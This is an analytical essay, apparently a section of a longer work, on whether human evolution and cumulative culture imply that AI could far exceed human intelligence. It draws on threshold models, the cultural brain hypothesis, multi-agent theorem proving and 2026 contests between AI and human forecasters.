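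The spread of farming is especially hard to explain by changes in the brain. Starting around 12,000 years ago, at least ten groups of people took it up independently within a few thousand years. Some lived in the Americas, which rising seas had already cut off from Asia. These isolated populations are unlikely to have all evolved greater intelligence at about the same time. A better explanation is that the end of the last ice age brought steadier growing seasons to all of them.

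Climate can't be the whole explanation, though. The period just before the last ice age, which began about 115,000 years ago, was also warm. *Homo sapiens* had existed for almost 200,000 years by then, yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that period. Perhaps those people lacked some mental ability that their descendants had. They may equally have lacked the tools or the knowledge of plants to farm, or had too small a population to need to.

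A defender of the threshold argument can point out that growth just past a threshold may be slow. Suppose that human knowledge grew with the Chicago reactor's $k$ of 1.0006, and that each round took a 25-year human generation. Knowledge would then double about every 29,000 years. Over 300,000 years it would increase about 1,300-fold, but nobody would have noticed any change within their lifetime. If each round took a day, the same $k$ would double knowledge in just over three years.

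These numbers are only illustrative, but they make the long wait compatible with a threshold. They also weaken the usual lesson for AI, because hominins would have crossed the threshold slowly. A fast takeoff in AI would require short rounds of improvement or a $k$ well above 1, and hominin history can't supply either figure.

### The least intelligent species that could start a civilization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" in *Science AMA series*, an online question session. He thinks humans filled this role because they got there first, and that they aren't especially well suited to it.

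If intelligence evolves slowly and a species builds a civilization soon after becoming capable of it, the first species to do so should be only just intelligent enough, because its intelligence would have had little time to increase further.

It is doubtful whether civilization did follow soon. If people were intelligent enough 300,000 years ago but lacked suitable conditions, they could have become considerably more intelligent before those conditions arose. Brain size shows no clear trend over most of that period, but intelligence could have changed without a change in brain size. Even so, 300,000 years is fairly short compared with the millions of years of hominin evolution, so Bostrom's claim may be roughly right.

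Civilization also takes more than intelligence. A sea animal might be more intelligent than a human and still be unable to light a fire or smelt copper. So at most, humans may be near the minimum intelligence needed for civilization in a species that also has hands, language and a life on land.

Humans could be barely intelligent enough for civilization and also close to the highest intelligence that brains can reach, if those two levels happen to be close together. To conclude that much greater intelligence is possible, Bostrom needs evidence about brains or machines beyond the fact that humans were the first species to build a civilization.

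### Gains that can happen only once

A threshold that humans have already crossed may not help AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky used this idea to argue carefully against his own expectations. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better. The more these advantages explain the gap between the two species, the less of it is due to larger brains and better mental algorithms. If learning to share knowledge was a one-time step, making an AI smarter than humans wouldn't repeat the gain. The 2025 companion text allows for something similar, since AI models had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning.

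Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the communication threshold, since people can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another and machines could. He also considers the reply that the first 1 percent might bring most of the benefit. In his example, a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of their knowledge could outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share all of it still couldn't outdo a hundred million who share 1 percent.

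The chain-reaction formula gives the opposite result. If a fraction $k$ of all knowledge survives each generation, the accumulated total is $1/(1-k)$ times what one generation discovers. Raising $k$ from 0 to 1 percent increases that total by only about 1 percent, while raising it from 1 to 99 percent multiplies the total by 99. The answer depends on which model is used, and nobody has data to choose between the models for minds beyond the human level. Yudkowsky's best historical counterexample is the printing press. It only made sharing knowledge more efficient, long after people had learned to speak and write, yet an industrial revolution followed.

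He admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. Every invention is in a sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new inventions have kept coming. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. Machines might cross others by rewriting their own code, spreading onto new hardware or carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are plausible, but how much each would add is unknown.

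### Have humans crossed the last threshold?

Generality might be a final threshold. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" establishes that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. The story has no superintelligences, only human-level minds on fast computers. The physicist David Deutsch defends a related view. He argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory. A commenter in *Why do people think humans are stupid* combines this view with Bostrom's, writing that humans may be "the dumbest universal learners" but are still universal, and that no further leap of that kind lies ahead.

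The idea resembles a basic result in computer science. A universal computer can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper could do the same by following the program's instructions one by one.

Yudkowsky replies that following instructions is different from understanding. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could in principle simulate John von Neumann's brain on paper, but would still not understand linear algebra. If following instructions were enough, he adds, even an immortal mouse might count as universal. The simulation would also be extremely slow. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, as Davidson and colleagues assume, simulating one second of its activity at one operation per second would take about 32 million years.

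Yudkowsky thinks generality comes in degrees. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, and some people never manage linear algebra. A mind that could quickly build itself suitable concepts for almost any problem would be more general than a human. He acknowledges that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within human understanding, but he considers this weak evidence against his view, since people would have trouble imagining a technology they couldn't understand.

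If Deutsch is right about universality, no idea is permanently beyond humans, but that would not limit how much faster or more reliably a machine could reach the same ideas. An AI that was no more general than a person but thought a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of human thinking in a year.

### Where growth starts and where it stops

Knowing that something has passed a threshold tells us that it will grow, without telling us how far. Suppose that two kinds of mind both start with an ability of 1 and at first double it with every step. One has a ceiling $C$ of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000. If growth slows as ability approaches the ceiling, following the standard growth curve, then ability after $t$ steps is

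$$A(t) = \frac{C \times 2^t}{C - 1 + 2^t}$$

| Steps after take-off | Ability with a ceiling of 1,000 | Ability with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 |

Two growth curves with different ceilings can be almost impossible to tell apart after five steps, even if one is about 500 times higher than the other after twenty steps. If the leap from chimpanzees to humans corresponds to the first five steps, it fits a ceiling about 30 times above human ability as well as one about 30,000 times above it. A ceiling only slightly above human ability would already have slowed the growth, but there is no record of hominin ability that could show such a slowdown.

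A reactor's take-off and its limit also depend on different things. The $k$ of a fresh pile of uranium determines whether the reaction will grow. The total energy it can release depends on how much fuel there is and on whether the pile melts or someone shuts it down.

In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case that AI could go far beyond humans on the speed of hardware and the ease of copying software, not on the threshold. They write that thresholds matter because they could leave people little time to react, but that their main conclusion holds whether AI surpasses humans quickly or slowly. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that AI may meet bottlenecks and plateaus, but see no reason why these should lie close to the human level. That is reasonable for limits that come from something only brains have, such as slow neurons,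 but limits that come from the difficulty of a task would apply to machines as well.

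## The claim that culture, not individual brains, made humans capable

Some critics of the threshold argument attribute human power to cumulative culture rather than to a change in the brain. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Chimpanzees lack our culture as well as our brains, so if these critics are right, a machine that was merely cleverer than a person might gain far less power than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and Vinding (2020) gives a fuller version in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*.

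Vinding thinks individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in their ability to learn language, their strong tendency to learn from others and their ability to cooperate well. Over time these differences produced symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. He calls both "zero-to-one" differences, which can happen only once. For example, physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superhuman physicist could only refine the prediction. He also points out that most of this change came after *Homo sapiens* evolved. The first members of our species could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but nobody was there to teach them.

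He concludes that one AI is unlikely to pull far ahead of the world suddenly and on its own. He also doubts that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes Hanson, who suggests that goldfish can't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. Because people can think abstractly, they should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

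The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds some comparisons that forecasters usually leave out. It starts from the chimpanzee comparison in Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't dominate the forest. The original post finds no general pattern of the cleverest animal in a place dominating the others. Human dominance may therefore depend on a particular divide between humans and other animals, and the post leaves open whether a similar divide separates humans from future AI.

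Vinding's case is weak where it separates a first step from a mere improvement. Chimpanzees use tools and learn some skills from one another, so they don't start at zero. He also treats the entire rise in human energy use, from food alone to today's level, as part of a single leap that can't be repeated, but that rise includes the industrial revolution, which came long after people had begun to improve on their ancestors' technology. Even if science can be invented only once, an improvement of that size in a machine's ability to do science would matter a great deal.

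### Explorers who starved

Much of the evidence for the cultural view comes from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University. In a March 2025 interview with Patel, *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he discussed European explorers who starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had normal human brains and modern equipment but didn't know how to find and prepare the local food. In one Australian case, the explorers' camels escaped and did well because camels can smell water from a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person.

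Some of this knowledge is very hard to work out alone. Bitter cassava contains cyanide. A quick rinse improves the taste, but the poison still slowly builds up in people who eat it. South American peoples developed a long process that removes the poison. Henrich thinks they could have done so without understanding the chemistry, because families who prepared cassava more thoroughly were healthier and others copied them. When cassava reached Africa without the full process, people who ate it fell ill.

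Hunting takes years to learn as well. Men are fastest in their early twenties, but in the communities anthropologists have studied, the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, hunters don't yet catch enough to feed themselves.

These cases show that a human brain can do little without suitable knowledge. They don't show that the brain is unimportant, since the foragers who thrived had human brains too. Chimpanzees raised in human households had much the same culture around them as the family's children, but they picked up only a small part of it. Capability depends on both culture and brains, as a field's area depends on both its length and its width. We can ask how much area an extra metre of length would add, but not how much of the area is due to length.

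### Apes and two-year-olds

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward that had moved. The social tasks tested whether participants could learn a solution by watching, communicate with the experimenter and work out what someone else was trying to do.

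On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the apes only 33 to 36 percent. The children already had much larger brains than the apes, but they were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects. They were better at the social skills people need to acquire a culture.

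The comparison may exaggerate that lead, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to read a member of another species. The test also can't explain the much larger gap between adults. An adult human would easily beat a chimpanzee at many physical reasoning tasks, partly because of schooling and partly because the brain keeps developing after the age of two.

If Herrmann's team is right, the decisive human ability was learning from others, which is an ability of individual brains, and a change in those brains made culture possible. The cultural explanation is therefore compatible with a threshold in the brain, and it suggests what the threshold was and why its effects took so long to appear.

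### How brains and knowledge could grow together

The cultural brain hypothesis holds that brains grew mainly to store and use information, much of it learned from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated this idea on a computer in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Each run starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and lasts 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution.

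Every simulated individual inherits four traits from one parent, with occasional mutations: its brain size, how likely it is to learn from others instead of alone, how likely it is to learn from adults other than its parent, and how well it picks out the most knowledgeable of those adults. It doesn't inherit any knowledge.

Young individuals learn in two rounds. In the first, they either copy their parent or learn alone. How much they can learn alone depends on their brain size, and how much they can copy depends on the parent's knowledge and the fidelity of copying, $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.9 and the parent has 10 units of knowledge, the child gets 9 on average, but chance errors sometimes give it more than 10. In the second round, they can learn alone again or copy another adult in their group. Brain size also limits the total knowledge an individual can hold.

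Large brains are dangerous if they are empty. An individual with no knowledge and a brain of size $b$ dies before reproducing with probability

$$\frac{b^2}{10{,}000}$$

which is 1 percent for a brain of size 10, 25 percent for one of size 50, and 100 percent for one of size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, by more in some environments than in others. In most runs it also brings more offspring. Groups benefit too, since each additional unit of average knowledge allows a group to support about ten more members.

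These rules can produce a feedback loop. More knowledge supports larger groups, which contain more knowledge worth copying. Larger brains then become useful for storing that knowledge, and individuals who have them add more. But the loop is hard to start, because copying is pointless while nobody knows much. In runs that began with a population of copiers, individuals who learned alone soon took over, and copying recovered only once they had discovered enough to make it worthwhile.

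Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the species' average knowledge by learning alone. Few simulation runs met this criterion. Copying had to be almost perfect if everyone started out learning alone, but fidelity above 0.85 was enough under a wide range of conditions if everyone started out copying. Cumulative culture was also more likely to emerge if the environment rewarded knowledge well and if earlier generations had been fairly good at learning alone. If a few individuals had most of the offspring, brains at first grew quickly through solitary learning, but populations often died out before copying could spread.

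*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the copied skills could be of almost any kind, including toolmaking and attracting mates, as long as they are mentally demanding, hard to copy well and helpful for having offspring.

### Comparing the model with living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the result of each run as a species and compared the correlations between traits across these species with those that biologists have found in real primates.

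| Traits | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

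The first two rows fit fairly well. The model would also explain why brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores, which copy one another less.

The last two rows are less impressive than they look. The simulation's positive correlations with length of youth appear only if the sample includes species that learn almost everything from others, as humans do. Among the moderate social learners, which Muthukrishna and colleagues compare to capuchins and chimpanzees, the correlations are slightly negative (−0.08 and −0.05). The observed correlations of 0.61 and 0.57 come from primates in general. The simulation's second round of learning also represents adolescence better than the whole of youth, so the comparison is only approximate.

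Biologists knew all four primate correlations before anyone built the model, and theories about cooperation or deception in large groups can also explain some of them. The simulation shows that a single process could produce several of the correlations, but not that this process made hominin brains grow.

If the hypothesis is correct, extra brain tissue became more valuable over time because there was more to learn from other people. The fourfold growth in brain size that Yudkowsky used as evidence about returns on brains would then show little about how much a larger brain helps someone think alone.

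### How a population can lose a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and they had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians. They made no bone tools or fitted clothing and caught no fish, although their ancestors had probably done all three. In 2004 Henrich proposed that Tasmania had too few people to keep its more difficult skills.

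In his model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, because copying is hard, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $\alpha$ is how much a typical copy loses and $\beta$ is how widely the copies vary. More learners mean a better chance that at least one beats the teacher, and the next generation can copy that person. The table uses $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, values chosen only to illustrate the effect.

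| Learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | +0.8 |
| 1 million | +5.4 |
| 1 billion | +12.3 |

With these values, a population needs about 4,500 learners to keep the skill. Only people who can learn from one another count toward that number, so a large population can also lose skills if it splits into isolated groups.

Krist Vaesen and three colleagues rejected this argument in 2016. They objected that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and don't search the whole population for the best teacher. Without that search, a larger population has much less of an advantage. They also argued that studies of recent hunter-gatherers don't generally find more complex tools in larger populations, and that archaeologists know too little about ancient population sizes to test the idea. Researchers also dispute whether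 the Tasmanians lost skills or gave up practices that no longer suited their way of life.

Muthukrishna and colleagues partly answer the first objection. At first, the individuals in their simulation don't copy adults other than their parents, but they evolve to do so under some conditions. The historical evidence is still mixed. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Malekula, which had the smallest population, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, which had the largest, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than half as many kinds as Yap, which had a smaller population.

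Experiments avoid the need to guess the size of ancient populations. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Players saw how to make both at the start and could later copy members of their group. Larger groups were less likely to let the designs get worse, improved them more often and were more likely to keep making both. This is good evidence that group size can matter when everyone can see everyone else's work, but it doesn't show that group size explains what happened in Tasmania.

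Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland studied copying in a 2012 model. New skills could arise by invention, by refining an old skill or by combining two, and skills disappeared when people failed to pass them on. Small improvements in copying had a larger effect on how much culture built up than any of the three sources of new skills. As in the chain-reaction model, a slight rise in the share of skills that survives can greatly increase the total. Among the sources of new skills, combination mattered most and pure invention hardly at all.

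### What an AI model starts with

The cultural argument is strongest against an imagined AI that starts with a superb brain and nothing to learn from. Real AI models learn from a large part of what people have written. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that someone in 1950 could have got much out of a modern language model, even with the code and computers, because there was no internet to train it on. That favours Henrich's view of where ability comes from, but it's no obstacle to AI today, because the text now exists.

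*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) goes further and treats these models mainly as a new way for people to use others' accumulated knowledge, as writing and print were. That is a fair account of a model answering a question from its training data, but it fits less well when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) pass their own discoveries on to other agents.

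Machines can also avoid the slowest parts of human culture, because developers can copy a trained model instead of teaching each new one. Agents can post a result where thousands of others can find it at once. Patel raised these advantages with Henrich and suggested that humans would look like the isolated Tasmanians to a large society of AIs.

Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", his term for a population that shares ideas, but said he had no strong opinions about these scenarios. He worried mainly about sameness, because many human innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and wars, droughts and epidemics keep forcing societies to try something new. A perfectly copied practice may also stop working when conditions change. He accepted that developers could address this by keeping many different versions.

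His 2004 equation helps to show how much sameness could matter. Perfect copying removes the loss, so $\alpha$ is zero and the gain in each generation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

If all the learners are identical and act identically, $\beta$ is zero too and nothing improves. With some variety, a thousand learners gain $7.5\beta$ per generation, and a million with the same variety gain $14.4\beta$. A million with half that variety would gain slightly less than the thousand, so developers can't make up for a lack of variety just by running more copies.

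Shorter generations make a much larger difference in this model. If human learners take 25 years to master a skill and pass it on, and AI agents take a day, the agents complete more than 9,000 generations in the time humans need for one. Henrich designed the equation for toolmaking, not software, and real research has delays that no agent can remove. But if the equation is even roughly right for AI, speed matters far more than the number of copies.

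### Artificial generations

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether culture can build up among artificial agents. The agents learned by trial and error to memorise a sequence of digits, to visit goals on a grid in the right order, or to find a short route between cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. A new agent could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. It was rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitation.

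In one version, each generation lasted a single episode. The agents' weights stayed fixed, and only their short-term memory of the task changed. In the other, each generation was a whole training run that began with an untrained network. The researchers compared the last generation with a single agent that had as much learning time as all the generations combined.

The generations usually did better than a single agent. In the version with full training runs, the second generation of sequence learners beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. The second generation also beat the single agent on the route problem, but later generations improved little.

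Culture isn't the only cause of this improvement. A network that trains for a long time tends to keep the behaviors it learned early, and starting again with a new network avoids that problem. When Cook and colleagues reset part of a single agent's network during training, the agent also improved, though combining resets with generations worked best. The researchers also chose the best performer of each generation for the next to watch, so selection contributed to the improvement too.

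Another of their results bears on Henrich's worry about copying. Before testing the short-term version, they trained agents alongside a demonstrator that knew the answers but made mistakes. If the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it and did worse later, when they had to improve on their predecessors, but they never learned to copy one that was too unreliable. The best accuracy varied by task but was always below 100%. Agents trained with a suitably flawed demonstrator eventually remembered sequences better than it did, so in this small setting the demonstrator's ability didn't limit its successors.

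### Dozens of agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Cook and colleagues' agents solved toy problems. In August 2026, a team of AI agents built up shared knowledge on a much larger scale while writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only after someone has written out every step in a formal language. Mathematicians had expected this work to take years.

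According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in the language Lean, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to work on next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote none of the mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

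Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, but they lost track of the state of the project, stopped working together effectively and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which others. Agents could use it to choose their next task and to search for results that others had already proved. This fits the claim in Henrich and Muthukrishna's *What Makes Us Smart* (2023) that institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

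The agents also corrected one another. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent dropped its planned approach. The copies were useful critics even though they ran on the same model, presumably because each had worked on different parts of the problem and so had different information. This reduces Henrich's worry about sameness but doesn't remove it, since the copies may still share blind spots.

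The project has two gaps as evidence about populations. Anthropic didn't report how far a single agent would have got with the same six billion tokens (pieces of text) of output. The agents also followed a known proof and built on years of human work, including Lean's main library and 106 files that they adapted from earlier projects. Like human mathematicians, they were adding to a culture they had inherited. AI can still go beyond the knowledge it inherits. Anthropic contrasts this project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

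### Why culture sets no human-level limit

Vinding's argument makes it less likely that a single, slightly cleverer AI would surpass everyone else as far as humans surpass chimpanzees. But AI developers can run many agents, give them a shared record and let each start from what the others have found. The relevant comparison is then between populations, and its outcome depends on how many agents there are, how much they differ, how well they share results and how quickly they learn.

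Individual ability still matters in a population. Cleverer agents make more discoveries for others to copy and judge better which ones to keep. In the simulations of Muthukrishna and colleagues, the species that gained most from copying had ancestors who were good at learning alone. A small improvement to a model could therefore matter more than it would in an isolated mind, because every copy would have it and would build on the others' results.

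Human history suggests that the limits of one brain don't limit what a population can achieve through culture. *Homo sapiens* accumulated the knowledge to go from stone tools to nuclear reactors without any clear increase in brain size, and no single person knows how to build everything in a modern city. The limits of one brain don't set a limit for machines either, whether they work alone or in the mixed groups of people and AI that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Culture* predicts will shape the future.

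A population of machines could learn much faster in some subjects than in others. Lean can check a proof without an experiment, so the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could build on one another's results almost immediately. The people who learned to process cassava had to wait months or years to find out who fell ill. Simulations may shorten some of these waits, but in farming and medicine a million agents would often have to wait as long as people do for a harvest or the results of a clinical trial.

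## The claim that humans are already near the top

Human technology advanced enormously while human brains stayed much the same size. Two arguments that humans are already near the top start from this fact. James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that natural selection stopped making people cleverer once culture took over, so no evolved mind anywhere will be much cleverer than ours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that tools freed human ability from the limits of biology long ago. They expect AI to far outperform humans at only a few real-world tasks, a prediction we can compare with results from 2026.

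### Miles's two ceilings

Miles describes two ceilings on evolved intelligence. The first applies to other animals and comes from living in groups. He argues that cleverer primates are better at cheating and that cheating breaks groups apart, so the cleverest species live in small groups. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. Such groups are too small for the division of labour and the teaching across generations that complex reasoning requires.

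Humans got past this ceiling through language, which the biologist John Maynard Smith counted as the last of eight major transitions in four billion years of evolution. Shared ideas could then unite thousands of unrelated people. Miles argues that behaviour no longer depended on natural selection after that, so selection stopped acting on intelligence, which stayed at this second ceiling. He expects intelligent aliens to have stopped at the same level, with an average IQ of around 100, however advanced their technology.

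The IQ figure adds nothing to the argument. Test designers set the human average at 100, so aliens who scaled their own tests the same way would also average 100, however capable they were.

His premise that selection ended with culture is also doubtful. Selection acts whenever people with some inherited trait leave more children than people without it, and culture often creates such differences. For example, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common among several herding peoples within the past ten thousand years, after their ancestors began keeping animals for milk.

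In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that gene variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with more of these variants had fewer children. Schooling is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and selection here favored less of it, but the finding contradicts the claim that selection no longer acts on such traits in a modern society. The cultural brain hypothesis also implies that culture strengthened selection for larger brains by giving people more to learn.

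Miles could fall back on the weaker claim that culture removed the upward pressure on intelligence. But without selection to remove harmful mutations, they would build up, and intelligence should slowly decline. He would still need something that holds intelligence in place.

Even if Miles is right, his second ceiling is biological. Food and childbirth limit brain size by making larger brains harder to feed and deliver. In his account, by contrast, selection for greater intelligence stops, which doesn't necessarily mean that greater intelligence is impossible. AI developers supply their own pressure toward greater capability. Miles limits his conclusion to what minds can reach "naturally", and he worries that AI systems developed in a similar way to animals would probably lack compassion.

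Bostrom thinks humans are barely intelligent enough for civilization. He starts from a similar premise, that culture took off about as soon as brains were good enough for it, but concludes that much greater intelligence is possible. Miles concludes that evolution will never produce it. These conclusions are compatible, and if both are true, machines could still be much more intelligent than any animal.

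### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking species and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can alter the planet's climate, yet their bodies and brains differ little from those of their distant ancestors. The added power comes from knowledge and technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology doesn't set the limit on what humans can do.

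Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say they don't know what lies beyond the period they describe. They compare AI with people who can use it as they use other tools, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

Someone who uses an AI and accepts every answer it gives will do exactly as well as the AI, so the claim could be true even if the person contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a human partner can already hardly do better than defer to the program. The relevant comparison for a ceiling on AI capability is between AI and people working without it, because comparing AI with people who use it tests whether those people still add anything.

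Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage over people in chess to speed. Programs calculate long sequences of moves much faster than people can, but few real-world tasks require such speed. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face a limit on performance that people have already nearly reached.

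### Irreducible error

They call this limit irreducible error, error that nobody can avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. It is a task ceiling, so it would apply to a machine as much as to a person.

Forecasting shows how it works. Suppose that an event has a probability $p$ of happening, given everything that anyone could know in advance, and that a forecaster gives it a probability $q$. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On average the forecaster will score

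$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right, $(q-p)^2$, is the forecaster's mistake and disappears if $q = p$. The second, $p(1-p)$, is the irreducible error. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an average error of 0.21 and someone who says 60 percent has an average error of 0.22, so even a perfect machine would do only slightly better than that person.

It is hard to know how much of the error is irreducible. Suppose that half of the events that look 70 percent likely are 90 percent likely and the other half are 50 percent. A forecaster who could tell them apart would average 0.17, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25. Some of the error that looked like chance would have come from missing information or poor analysis.

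Assuming that people are close to this limit, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals did better by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck.

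| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The best individuals were still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the summer Metaculus Cup, another contest on the site, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

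Researchers have also compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically level with them. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

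Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists several objections to that comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one could eventually come out ahead by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its estimate of human skill becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because it scores people and bots against each other.

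Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction roughly holds so far, since the best comparisons show AI level with trained forecasters rather than clearly ahead. But this doesn't yet support their reason for it, which is that people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, the bots should now stop improving. The bots went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year, and two seasons of near-equality are too few to show a plateau.

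Both contests pit people against AI, so neither measures how well a good forecaster could do with one of these systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) adds that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote suggests that little room for improvement remains. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent on American football games and 6 percent on film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which nobody does for elections or wars.

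The blog's figures support this reply. Always forecasting 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasters improved on that by 0.04 in the sports data, but Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13, which puts their score at about 0.12. Irreducible error on those questions therefore can't be much above 0.12, but it could be anywhere below that.

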